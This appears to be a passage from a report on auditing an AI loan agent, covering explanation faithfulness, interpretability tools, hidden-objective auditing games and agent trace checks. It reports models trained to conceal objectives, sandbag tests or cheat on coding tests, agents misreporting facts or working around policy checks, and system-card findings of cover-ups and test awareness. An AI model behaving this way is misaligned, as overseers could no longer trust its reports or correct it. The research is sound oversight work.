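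Written reasoning is most dependable when the model can't do the task without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful in these cases. If the lender's agent has to add up twelve months of irregular income from bank statements, it probably needs to write down the intermediate totals, which an auditor can follow. But it may not need to write anything to judge whether the applicant seems reliable. The same paper cites evidence that models often continue writing long after they have reached an answer.

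An auditor can test how much an agent's answer depends on its written reasoning if the model's supplier lets her edit that reasoning. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied a lot between tasks. If the agent still refuses an applicant after the auditor changes a total given as decisive in its reasoning, the total probably wasn't decisive. Even if the decision changes, the reasoning may omit something else that affected it, as Arcuschin and colleagues point out about tasks that require written reasoning.

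Mayne and colleagues make the case for explanations by testing whether they help an observer predict what a model will do next. They asked 18 models to judge, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain the answer. Other models then predicted the first model's answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

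gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the percentage reduction in the predictors' error rate, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 79% is a gain of 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Gains ranged from 11% to about 37% across the 18 models. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same answers by models from other families (such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3), which suggests that the models' own explanations contained some information an outsider would not have had. The conclusion held when the predictors saw the models' written reasoning instead.

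But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. But it swerved when the sexes were reversed. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure describes average cases and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

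Explanations can also help a monitor (a person or program that screens a system's work for problems), but the benefit may be small. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna score transcripts for signs that a model had tailored its answer to the user. It ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the reasoning to the question and answer improved this by one or two percentage points when the clue was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the clue came through a tool. Measurements of a model's internal activity may be an alternative. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a finding that they predicted the use of hints as well as a monitor that read all the reasoning did.

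### An AI companion that claimed to remember

Users often believe a system's statements about itself. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) checked such beliefs against the system's code and logs. They had built an AI companion called Lita, which chatted with nine of their colleagues in Japanese for about a month. Lita stored facts about each user, observations of the user's habits, and notes on how it was changing itself. When a new observation or note resembled an old one, the software was supposed to merge them and raise the confidence assigned to the result.

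This never happened for the habits and the notes. To compare two entries, the software split them into words at the spaces and looked for at least three words in common. Japanese is written without spaces, so the software treated each entry as a single word and never found a match. Every entry's confidence stayed at its starting value. The store of habits kept filling up and lost 73.6% of its 402 observations. The losses were heaviest for the people who talked to Lita most.

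The users had no way to see this. They rated Lita's memory of past conversations at 67% of the scale, and that part of the software did work. They rated its understanding of their interests at 50%, although the process meant to build that understanding had never run. Only one of the nine accepted Lita's claim that talking with them had changed it. Ikeda himself had checked Lita's self-description against its stored notes twice, four months before the audit uncovered the fault. The notes were all there, but nothing in them showed that the software had failed to combine them.

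Nine colleagues are too few to show how users in general judge such claims, and the survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not match anyone's ratings to that person's logs. The evidence about the software is much firmer, because the code could not have worked on Japanese text. Ikeda and Ishikawa label each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved. The logs contradict the claim that Lita built up its understanding as designed, but they don't rule out that it understood its users in some other way, so that remains unresolved.

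### What an auditor should check before relying on an explanation

An auditor can treat the agent's explanation in the same way, by splitting it into claims and finding evidence for each that doesn't come from the agent. Suppose the agent writes that it read the credit report, that the applicant's debts were 45% of her income, that it refused her for this reason, and that her address played no part.

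| Claim | Independent check | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It read the credit report | The log of the agent's actions | No record that the agent opened the report |
| Debts were 45% of income | The original documents | A different figure |
| It refused her because of her debts | The same file with lower debts, submitted several times | The agent still refuses |
| Her address played no part | Many pairs of files that differ only in postcode | Decisions that change with the postcode more often than between identical copies |

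If the agent still refuses the file when the debts are lowered, the debts may have been irrelevant, or a second reason may have been enough on its own, as in the two-rule loan. Either way, the explanation was inadequate. The claim about the address is the hardest to confirm. If changing the postcode makes no difference across many files, the agent probably ignored it in this one, but the test could have missed an effect that appears only in rare combinations of inputs.

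Having a person or another model judge whether the explanation is convincing isn't enough. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes an answer that two leading language models scored at 0.85 or higher out of 1, although, according to the log, the agent had never retrieved the document the answer depended on.

The auditor should also choose at random which explanations to check, since the lender would offer its best ones. By the rule of three, she would need to find no misleading explanations among 60 to say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% mislead. If the agent's explanations were as unreliable as those Mayne and colleagues tested, she would expect to find at least three misleading ones among the 60.

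## Examining the computation inside a model

An auditor who can't rely on the agent's account of a refusal can try to examine the computation that produced the refusal. This requires white-box access to the agent's language model, which the lender can grant only if it runs a model with downloadable weights. If the scoring model is a traditional linear scorecard, she can read it without special tools, because it is a list of points for each answer on the form. A language model has billions of weights that can't be understood individually, so researchers have developed tools to find out what groups of them do.

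### Probes, features and circuits

As a language model reads a loan file, each layer passes its activations to the next. A probe is a classifier trained on these activations. To find out whether the agent's model represents ethnicity, an auditor collects activations for several thousand applicants whose ethnicity she knows, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. If the probe is right 95% of the time on files that never state anyone's ethnicity, the activations contain enough information to identify it, but the model may or may not use that information.

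A probe finds only what the auditor thought to look for. For a more open-ended search, she can use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

activations ≈ baseline + f₁ × pattern₁ + f₂ × pattern₂ + …

Almost all of the strengths f are zero for any given word. Each pattern is called a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the text where it is strong. If a feature is strong on "seasonal work" and "cash in hand", they might label it "irregular income". The label is a guess, and the feature might also respond to informal writing.

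Features and probes describe the activations at one point in the model. To explain how a model combines information across its layers, researchers trace circuits, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as graphs showing how components affect each other. A researcher can replace the activity passing along a connection with activity from a different input, see whether the answer changes, and keep only the connections that matter. This takes a lot of work even in small models. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports 32,491 such connections in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Faster methods use gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once.

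### From a representation to a cause

Suppose the lender's scoring model is a neural network after all, and that one of its layers holds two quantities for each applicant. The first, a, summarises her finances. The second, e, is +1 for one ethnic group and −1 for another. The auditor doesn't know which of two formulas the later layers apply. A probe would read e perfectly in either case, so it can't help her decide. She therefore takes an applicant with a = 0.5 and e = −1, changes e to +1 partway through the computation and leaves a alone:

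| Formula in the later layers | Score with e = −1 | Score with e = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 + 20a | 610 | 610 |
| 600 + 20a + 15e | 595 | 625 |

Suppose an auditor changes a model's internal representation of an applicant's ethnicity, and the cut-off for approval is 600. If the applicant's score stays at 610, the model represents ethnicity but doesn't use it for this decision. If the score rises from 595 to 625, turning a refusal into an approval, the model uses it. The test works like changing the postcode on a form, except that the auditor changes a state inside the model.

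Examining the computation inside a model is most useful when an auditor cannot test the effect of a trait by changing a single input field. An applicant's ethnicity, for example, may show in her name, her school and the way she writes, and an auditor who rewrote all of these could easily change something else as well. If the model combines these clues into one internal state, the auditor can change that state and leave the application as it is.

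In a real model, the state that tracks ethnicity may also carry information about social class or postcode, and an edit may leave the network in a condition that no real file would produce. To guard against this, the auditor can take the replacement activity from another real file. She can also make random edits of the same size to check whether any disturbance would have changed the decision.

### Race inferred from names

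Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, ran such a test on two small language models that judged fictitious applicants for university places and jobs. Only the applicants' names suggested their race. One of the models, Gemma 2B, admitted 62% of applicants with white names and 50% of those with Black names.

The researchers looked for the part of Gemma's activity that carried race. They took pairs of applicants, a source and a target, and computed

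new activity = target's activity without its race part + source's race part

The researchers then searched Gemma's internal state for a "race part" that, when changed, made the decision match the one Gemma gave when they put the source's name on the target's profile. At the best layer, the two decisions matched in 85% of admissions cases and 84% of hiring cases. Guessing would have matched about half, because the researchers had balanced the test pairs. Changing this part of the internal state had much the same effect as changing the name.

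Next, they replaced every applicant's race part with the average across applicants. In admissions, the 12-point gap in favour of white names became a 5-point gap in favour of Black names. In hiring, a 7.5-point gap became a 1.5-point gap in the opposite direction. Their overall measure of bias fell by 58% in admissions and 38% in hiring. By contrast, telling Gemma not to discriminate increased the measured bias in both tasks.

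The race part took up 500 of the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma's activity, so it could also contain a lot of information besides race. When the researchers deleted it instead of averaging it, Gemma rejected every job applicant, but it did the same when they deleted 500 random dimensions. An auditor who tried only deletion could therefore mistake damage to the model for discrimination.

The finding also depended on the format of the file. When the researchers presented similar university applications as bulleted lists, averaging the race part they had found in prose applications cut the acceptance rate from 41% to less than 4%. An auditor would therefore have to locate the race part again using the lender's own files. Karvonen and Marks had more success in their realistic hiring tests. Racial gaps of up to 7.6% remained after they told the models not to discriminate, and internal edits usually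 reduced these to below 2.5%, even when the only clue to race was the applicant's college.

### Looking for a planted objective

These researchers knew they were looking for race, but an auditor may have to find a fault that nobody has described to her. Researchers study this with blind auditing games, in which they plant a fault in a model and ask others to find it without telling them what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. They also trained it to conceal this objective.

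*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in a blind auditing game run by Marks and colleagues found the model's concealed objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) says the teams identified it by inspecting which sparse autoencoder features were active. But Marks and colleagues also used techniques that don't look inside the model, such as having it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The exercise shows that auditors can find a concealed objective, but it is too small to measure how much the internal tools contributed. In another blind game, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

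People can't replay such a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which they could restart for each game. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which made 56 models in all. The investigator could chat with a model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

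With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used another language model to write many varied prompts, without looking inside the target model. The most effective one had the target continue raw text outside the usual chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. An outside auditor may need the supplier's permission for this too, since ordinary customers often get only the chat format.

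Five internal tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the average success rate was almost four percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone. The worst tool adjusted a model's activity to make it more honest, and the success rate across all models fell to 22.3%. The adjusted models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

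The averages combine very different results for different behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. With two of the tools that relied on varied prompts, it succeeded in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and none of the internal tools helped to expose it. When the investigator had this model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

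Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often produced good evidence that the investigator failed to use. One model cheated on programming tests, and its features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Stronger investigators might do better. *How to train your model organism* (2026), a later study of medical models with planted biases, suggests that success also depends heavily on the model being audited. The more often a model's own output described its bias, the more often the auditing agent found that bias without internal tools (correlation 0.79).

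### Recovering a rule over ten fields

The test most like the lender's case comes from Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of them. An AI auditor saw ten random examples with the model's decisions, and sometimes the output of one tool, then had to predict the decisions on new cases. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some had no training in explanation, and others confidently described a false rule. The percentages of correct predictions were:

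| Auditor's evidence besides the examples | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Best gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Among the internal tools, only the gradient methods reliably helped, and truthful explanations helped more than any of them. Zhong and colleagues found that whether a field was part of the rule explained about 56% of the variation in the importance that the best gradient method assigned to fields. For the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activity into words, it explained only 2%, while the field's identity explained 47%. The logit lens mostly showed that the model had read a field called "colour", and gave little indication of whether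 the colour affected its decision. An auditor who used it on the lender's agent could see that the agent had read an applicant's ethnicity and wrongly conclude that ethnicity affected its decision.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any internal tool can improve the best possible predictions:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here, I is the information, in nats, that the tool gives about the model's decision beyond what the auditor can already learn from the new case, her examples and the model's explanation. If I is 0.02, the gain can't exceed √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the tool only repeats what she could have learned by asking, the gain is zero.

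An auditor of the lender could probably do without gradients in many cases. The gradient method's lead was about 10 points when the auditor had three examples, and it narrowed as the number of examples grew. A program that searched for simple rules consistent with the ten examples, without any internal access, was right about the models with false explanations 78.5% of the time, almost as often as the best gradient method, though it had the advantage of being given the form of the rule. The lender's auditor can also choose her test files and send thousands of them, which the auditors in this experiment could not do.

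More skilful use of the tools might not improve the results much. Zhong and colleagues had an AI research agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the auditor. The agent improved on the best gradient method by only one or two percentage points and found no new source of information inside the models.

### Internal evidence from the wrong case

Even informative readings are of little use if the person or program writing the audit report misreads them. To test this, Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, had a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write reports about 60 passages from AI laws and policies. The model wrote ten reports on each passage, 600 in total, with Yoo keeping the instructions the same but changing the evidence supplied with the passage. Some versions of this evidence included highlights from the passage, and others included readings from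 inside a second model, Gemma 2 2B, such as the features that were active as it processed the passage. In one version, Yoo swapped in internal readings from a different passage without telling the report writer.

Reviewers wrote reference answers before seeing any reports, then scored the reports from four of the versions on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Evidence added to the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
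|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal readings | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Highlights and internal readings | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal readings from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Reports with the right internal readings cited an average of 10.1 pieces of evidence, compared with 9.7 for those with the wrong readings. The writer cited 93% of the available sparse autoencoder entries when they belonged to the passage and 96% when they didn't. Of the 60 reports with the wrong readings, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse, and only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. Someone who checked only whether the conclusions were sensible would have accepted most of the reports with the wrong readings.

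This is good evidence that a small language model will cite whatever it is given. It is not good evidence that internal readings are uninformative, because the answers were already in the passages and the readings had little to add. Human auditors and stronger models might also have noticed the mismatch. Highlights combined with internal readings scored best for usefulness, but the combination contained 23 items on average, compared with three for highlights alone, so the benefit may have come from the larger amount of material.

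Yoo also intervened on Gemma's internal states to see which ones affected its answers to questions about obligations. Only two layers passed this test, at the last word of the prompt, and none passed when the prompt was reworded. The reports cited broad feature labels such as "transparency" as though they explained the policy. An auditor of the lender can use Yoo's control by giving whoever writes her report the internal readings from another applicant's file. If the writer presents the conclusions and citations just as confidently, the readings weren't supporting them.

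### Several explanations of one computation

Competent auditors can also explain the same model in different ways. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks so small that the researchers could list every candidate explanation of how the networks performed simple logical tasks. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

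Mahale measured how much this would matter if a company had to file a circuit as evidence of how its system works. The test used GPT-2 small and a standard task in which the model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and 7,561 of them produced a usable circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim about which layers were responsible and how widely the work was spread. The flip rate is the chance that two combinations lead to different claims:

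flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

where N is the number of combinations, n is the number that lead to a particular claim, and the sum runs over all the claims. If six of ten analysts say that early layers are responsible and four say late layers, the flip rate is 1 − (30 + 12) / 90, or 53%.

Mahale's flip rate was 73.2%. The most common claim, supported by 41% of the circuits, was that the early layers performed the computation, and the next most common, supported by 28%, was that the late layers did. Much of the disagreement arose because the settings produced circuits of very different sizes. Among circuits of the same size, the flip rate was 27%, compared with 42% for random circuits. The method therefore finds something real, but two auditors could still easily contradict each other. Mahale proposes that a company file such a claim only if a large majority of reasonable settings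 support it, with 80% the lowest threshold considered.

Mahale checked whether the different circuits did the same job and found that they barely agreed more than chance would predict about which sentences they completed correctly. The differences between these circuits therefore can't be dismissed as harmless, although Mahale studied only one model and one task. Differences may be harmless in other cases, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits made of different parts can do the same job in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

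*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also considers a more practical reply, which is to require only that an explanation predict or control what the model does. This standard suits the lender's case. If one auditor turns refusals into approvals by changing an internal state that tracks ethnicity, and a second auditor gets the same result by changing a different state, the second finding doesn't refute the first.

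Non-uniqueness is a bigger problem when an auditor finds that a state has no effect. If two states in the model track ethnicity and either is enough for a refusal, changing only one will not reverse the refusal, just as changing only the postcode did not in the two-rule loan. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative groups of neurons were common when a language model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Decisions about borderline applicants may therefore be the hardest to explain, and ethnicity is also most likely to change the outcome for these applicants. In the same study, two standard ways of disabling neurons, setting them to zero and replacing their activity with that from another input, gave completely different results for the same neurons. An auditor should try both before reporting that a state has no effect.

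### Planted flaws and partial views

Tests with planted faults may also make the internal tools look better than they are. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to give 61 small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They matched the models on how often the quirk appeared, so that differences in how easily the tools found it would reflect the training, and those differences were large. Quirks blended into a model's original training data were often harder to find than quirks added afterwards, and harder still when a model had learned the quirk from another model's answers. Sparse autoencoders gave little useful signal in these models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise says it is unclear whether improvements measured on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

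The racial biases studied by Nguyen and Tan and by Karvonen and Marks are a partial answer, because nobody had planted them and internal edits still reduced them. But those researchers knew which bias they were looking for. Planting faults is still the only practical way to count how many an auditor misses, because nobody has a complete list of the natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which of those models most resembles a future system.

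The tools also cover only part of a model. Sheshadri and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to one of Llama's 80 layers while the model answered 50 generic prompts, and they discarded places where the active features seemed unrelated to each other. They could have missed a fault that appeared in another layer or only on unusual loan files. A positive finding still holds, because a state that changes decisions does so whatever the other layers contain. But an auditor who finds nothing in one layer can't conclude that ethnicity doesn't affect the model's decisions.

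### Internal evidence in system cards

Anthropic already uses evidence from inside its models to decide how far to trust them, and describes this evidence in system cards, the reports it publishes with new releases. Its *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes analyses of the model's internal computation during destructive actions and in cases where it covered up wrongdoing. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the methods, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The autoencoder's features had labels such as "avoiding suspicion", and Anthropic used gradients to identify those that affected behaviour.

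Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 concludes from the model's internal activity that, while taking some reckless actions, it was aware that they were transgressive. The card also reports that the model thought about being graded more often as training progressed, and less often in real use. When researchers suppressed these thoughts, the model communicated differently in coding tasks. This result is causal evidence, which is what the lender's auditor wants about ethnicity, whereas the conclusion about reckless actions concerns what the model represented at the time.

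The autumn figure of 43% for test awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2 depends more on judgement. As cheema explains, an investigator with internal tools reviewed each transcript and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. Scores of 2 to 5 meant the evidence was weak or the awareness was unconnected to anything the model did, and the 43% were the transcripts that scored 6 or more. Even if the judge sees a connection in the readings, that doesn't show that the model would have chosen differently without the awareness. An outside auditor could test the judge as Yoo tested the report writer, by supplying readings from the wrong transcripts and counting how many still scored 6 or more.

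## Checking the steps an AI agent takes

An auditor can follow much of what the lender's AI agent does without examining the inside of its language model. The model only produces text. To fetch a credit report or update the loan database, it writes a request, and ordinary software called a harness carries out the request and returns the result. Every request and result passes through the harness, so it can record them all in a trace. An auditor can use the trace to check whether the agent opened the right person's credit report, which she could not learn from the refusal letter.

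### What the trace has to contain

A log can include an action without enough detail to reconstruct it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows a database query but not what the agent asked for or what came back. At the lender, an auditor with such a log would know that the agent had requested a credit report, but not whether the report belonged to the applicant or to someone with the same name.

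The log also needs to include failed attempts. Suppose a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewords it, and an employee approves the second version. If the log shows only the email that was sent, the auditor can't tell whether the agent fixed the problem or found a way around the check. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) assesses harm over a sequence of actions rather than one action at a time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers also log the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. This can help an auditor decide what to investigate, though the logged reasoning may not reflect how the agent actually made its decisions.

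One missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however long the log is. For example, the lender might require an employee to approve every refusal of a loan above £20,000. If the log has no field for approvals, the auditor can't tell whether the agent complied. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable from the record. To avoid this, the lender has to work out which fields each rule needs before it sets up the log.

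Even a complete trace shows only what the agent read and did. The auditor still needs pairs of test files that differ in only one detail, such as the applicant's postcode, to find out whether that detail affected the decision.

### Comparing actions and statements with the record

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, divide what an agent does into reading data, changing data and communicating with people. They then make four comparisons, which would work like this at the lender:

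| Comparison | Example of a breach |
|---|---|
| Statements with the data the agent read | The credit report lists debts of £6,000, and the agent tells the applicant she owes £9,000 |
| Statements about policy with the actual policy | The agent says the lender never lends to self-employed people, but the policy only requires two years of accounts |
| Actions with the policy | The agent refuses an incomplete application without asking for the missing payslips |
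| Statements with actions | The agent writes that it has sent the file to a loan officer, but never sends it |

Some breaches can be detected only from the timing of an agent's steps. *PROBE* (2026) describes a travel agent program that books a flight before the customer has confirmed the itinerary and price. The booking may be correct and every message polite, so an auditor who checked only the booking or only the messages would find nothing wrong. She has to check the conversation and the time and details of the booking request against the rule about confirmation.

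### Correct results and broken rules

Cao and colleagues used these comparisons to count corrupt successes, which are tasks that end in the right state even though the agent broke a required rule. They used τ-bench, a popular set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent must follow a written policy while helping customers of an airline or an online shop. Success depends largely on whether the agent leaves the database in the right state. Three models, GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, attempted each task four times, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer.

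To pass, a successful attempt had to satisfy the four comparisons and two further checks: whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes, and whether it answered her direct questions. The corrupt share is

corrupt share = 1 − (rate of successes that pass all six checks / rate of all successes)

GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of attempts at the retail tasks, but only 58% were successes that passed every check, so 1 − 58/79, or 27%, of its successes were corrupt. The full results, in percentages, were:

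| Tasks and model | Success | Success with all checks passed | Corrupt share | Success in all four attempts | The same, with all checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 79 | 58 | 27 | 58 | 24 |
| Retail, Kimi | 61 | 27 | 56 | 31 | 4 |
| Retail, Mistral | 68 | 16 | 76 | 46 | 3 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60 | 44 | 27 | 44 | 18 |
| Airline, Kimi | 48 | 30 | 38 | 28 | 6 |
| Airline, Mistral | 40 | 9 | 78 | 18 | 2 |

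A company choosing a retail agent by results alone would have preferred Mistral to Kimi, but Kimi ranks higher once the checks are applied. The last column shows how many tasks each model completed properly in all four attempts, which matters most to a business that handles the same kind of request every day. No model exceeded 24%.

An airline customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. GPT-5 looked up her account, which listed her as a regular member, but then passed her to a human colleague with a note describing her as Gold. The benchmark counted this as a success because the agent had looked up the account and left the database unchanged. The colleague might well have trusted the note and overpaid her. In another case, Kimi changed a reservation correctly but told the customer that an 11 p.m. flight would leave at 5 p.m.

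The percentages of corrupt successes combine very different kinds of faults. Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and recorded an action or decision against policy in only 50 of them. The others involved false statements, promises the agent didn't keep, or ignored questions and wishes. Some of these faults would matter a great deal to a customer and others hardly at all, but any of them disqualifies an attempt. All three models also date from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often current agents break rules.

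A language model, GPT-5, did most of the judging. The researchers reviewed the 131 airline cases by hand and agreed with GPT-5 on 124. This supports the violations GPT-5 reported but doesn't show how many it missed. GPT-5 also judged its own transcripts, so its corrupt share may be low partly because, as the judge, it missed violations that it had also failed to recognize as the agent.

The manual review exposed faults in the benchmark too. A customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the policy did not allow her to cancel. GPT-5 refused, as it should have, and eventually offered her a new booking for $186. She accepted, but the program playing her ended the conversation in the same message, before GPT-5 could make the booking. The benchmark gave it full marks because the database hadn't changed. If GPT-5 had made the booking, which the policy allowed, it would have scored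 zero. An auditor who relies on benchmark scores should therefore read some of the transcripts behind them.

Rules can also get lost when several agents work together. *AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) describes a team in which one agent specifies a verified piece of software, a second names a different one, and a third writes valid installation instructions that leave out the verified software. The instructions pass every check on the final output. In tests of four fairly small models, the way the agents were connected explained 7% to 40% of the variation in how far marked information travelled. More was lost when one agent had to merge messages from several others. If one of the lender's agents merges summaries written by two others, an instruction to ignore the applicant's postcode could disappear. The auditor therefore needs the messages between agents as well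 as the final decision.

### Harmful breaches and harmless deviations

An auditor who counts every broken rule will find many. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses a language model to check traces against them. For an airline agent, it extracted 68 rules about what the agent could say and 36 about the order of its steps. On tasks from a later version of τ-bench, it found at least one violation in 48 of 58 traces in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score for the outcome.

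The most common violation was messaging the customer and calling a tool at the same time, which the instructions forbade. It accounted for 449 of the 723 violations in Claude's traces and did not necessarily change the outcome. Another model, o4-mini, never did this, but seven times it changed an account without verifying the customer's identity, which neither of the other models did. A manager worried about fraud would therefore probably not choose o4-mini, even though it looks best on raw counts.

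The auditor should judge a breach by what the rule protects against and what would happen if the agent broke it regularly, not just by whether anyone was harmed. Skipping an identity check does no damage if the caller is genuine, but sooner or later a caller will be an impostor. The skipped checks are therefore serious, while the combined messages probably aren't. Some breaches fall in between. Claude sometimes added up prices without the required calculator tool, and in one example it got the sum right. The lender could tolerate a skipped calculation step in small talk about monthly payments, but not in the debt total that decides a loan.

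The auditor can also test whether a particular breach affected a decision. If the agent refused an applicant without requesting her missing payslips, the auditor can add the payslips and run the file again several times. If the agent then approves the loan, the omission may have caused the refusal. If it still refuses, the omission probably made no difference to her, but the same omission could affect the next applicant.

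A single combined score tends to hide these distinctions. AgentPex caps a trace's overall score at the lowest score in any category it treats as critical. In one trace, four minor lapses of tone reduced the score for the agent's messages to 85 out of 100, which became the overall score. The tool can also penalise a single mistake twice if it has extracted the same rule under two headings. An auditor's report would be more useful if it listed serious breaches individually.

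There is less evidence from working businesses than from benchmarks. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) reports a four-week audit of an online retailer's marketing agent, which completed 92% of its tasks. Violations were visible in 8% of the outcomes, but reconstructing the circumstances in which the agent had acted revealed a high level of unresolved policy risk.

### Checks by code and checks by a model

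Some rules are precise enough for a short program to check, such as a rule that an identity check must come before a change to an account, or that the name and date of birth on a credit report must match the application. The program gives the same answer every time and costs almost nothing to run. Other rules depend on meaning, such as a rule that refusal letters must not mislead, and someone has to interpret them.

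Flynt argues for using code wherever possible. The GroundEval software checks what an agent searched for, what it opened and what it had permission to see. In the case that fooled two leading models, the agent said that a colleague had not created a page on a certain day, although the agent had never opened that page. The code scored this answer 0. The case shows that a convincing answer is weak evidence of a proper search, but the models saw only the question and the answer, and might not have been fooled if they had also seen the trace.

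In another of Flynt's examples, an agent had to work out whether an employee in human resources could have known about a design discussion. It read transcripts that her department wasn't allowed to open and concluded that she could have known about it. The code recorded seven access violations. To catch them, it needed a list of which roles could open which records, and someone has to write such requirements down before code can enforce them. GroundEval drafts them from an observed run of an agent, and a person corrects the draft. A requirement that never came up during that run will be missing unless the person notices the omission. The software also can't detect information that someone placed in the agent's instructions, because the agent never had to fetch it.

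Model judges have an advantage over mechanical checks when nobody can list every breach in advance. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested whether agents stayed within the limits of an assignment, and a model judge identified many violations that a mechanical check of the results had missed. Simple matching could have caught only a small fraction of these. To catch the rest, a programmer would have had to anticipate every forbidden machine, alias and operation.

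The lender's auditor can use code to check the order of steps and the arithmetic, and a model to check the letters. She should then check by hand a sample of the traces the model flagged and a sample of those it passed. Small samples are weak evidence of the model's accuracy. Sharma and colleagues had people review 13 violations that AgentPex had flagged in agents' messages, and all 13 were genuine, but by the reasoning behind the rule of three, up to about a fifth of such flags could still be wrong.

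Neither method shows how an agent would behave under a rule that no case in the audit triggered. *PROBE* reports that a fixed script of test conversations covered only 5% of the policies under test, and 55% when the script included advance information about what triggered each policy. If no applicant in the auditor's sample disputed a credit report, the traces can't show her how the agent handles disputes.

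### Who wrote the log

All of these checks assume that the log is true and complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented case to show what it takes to establish this. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. To make this checkable, the paper narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March, and requires that a signed-in employee approved both the recipient and the attachment before each email was sent. Three separate systems keep relevant records: the agent logs what it did, an authorisation server logs approvals, and a mail gateway logs deliveries.

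| What the auditor finds | What she can conclude |
|---|---|
| The agent's settings include an approval step | Nothing about March, because settings don't show what the agent sent |
| All three logs agree about one email | That email complied |
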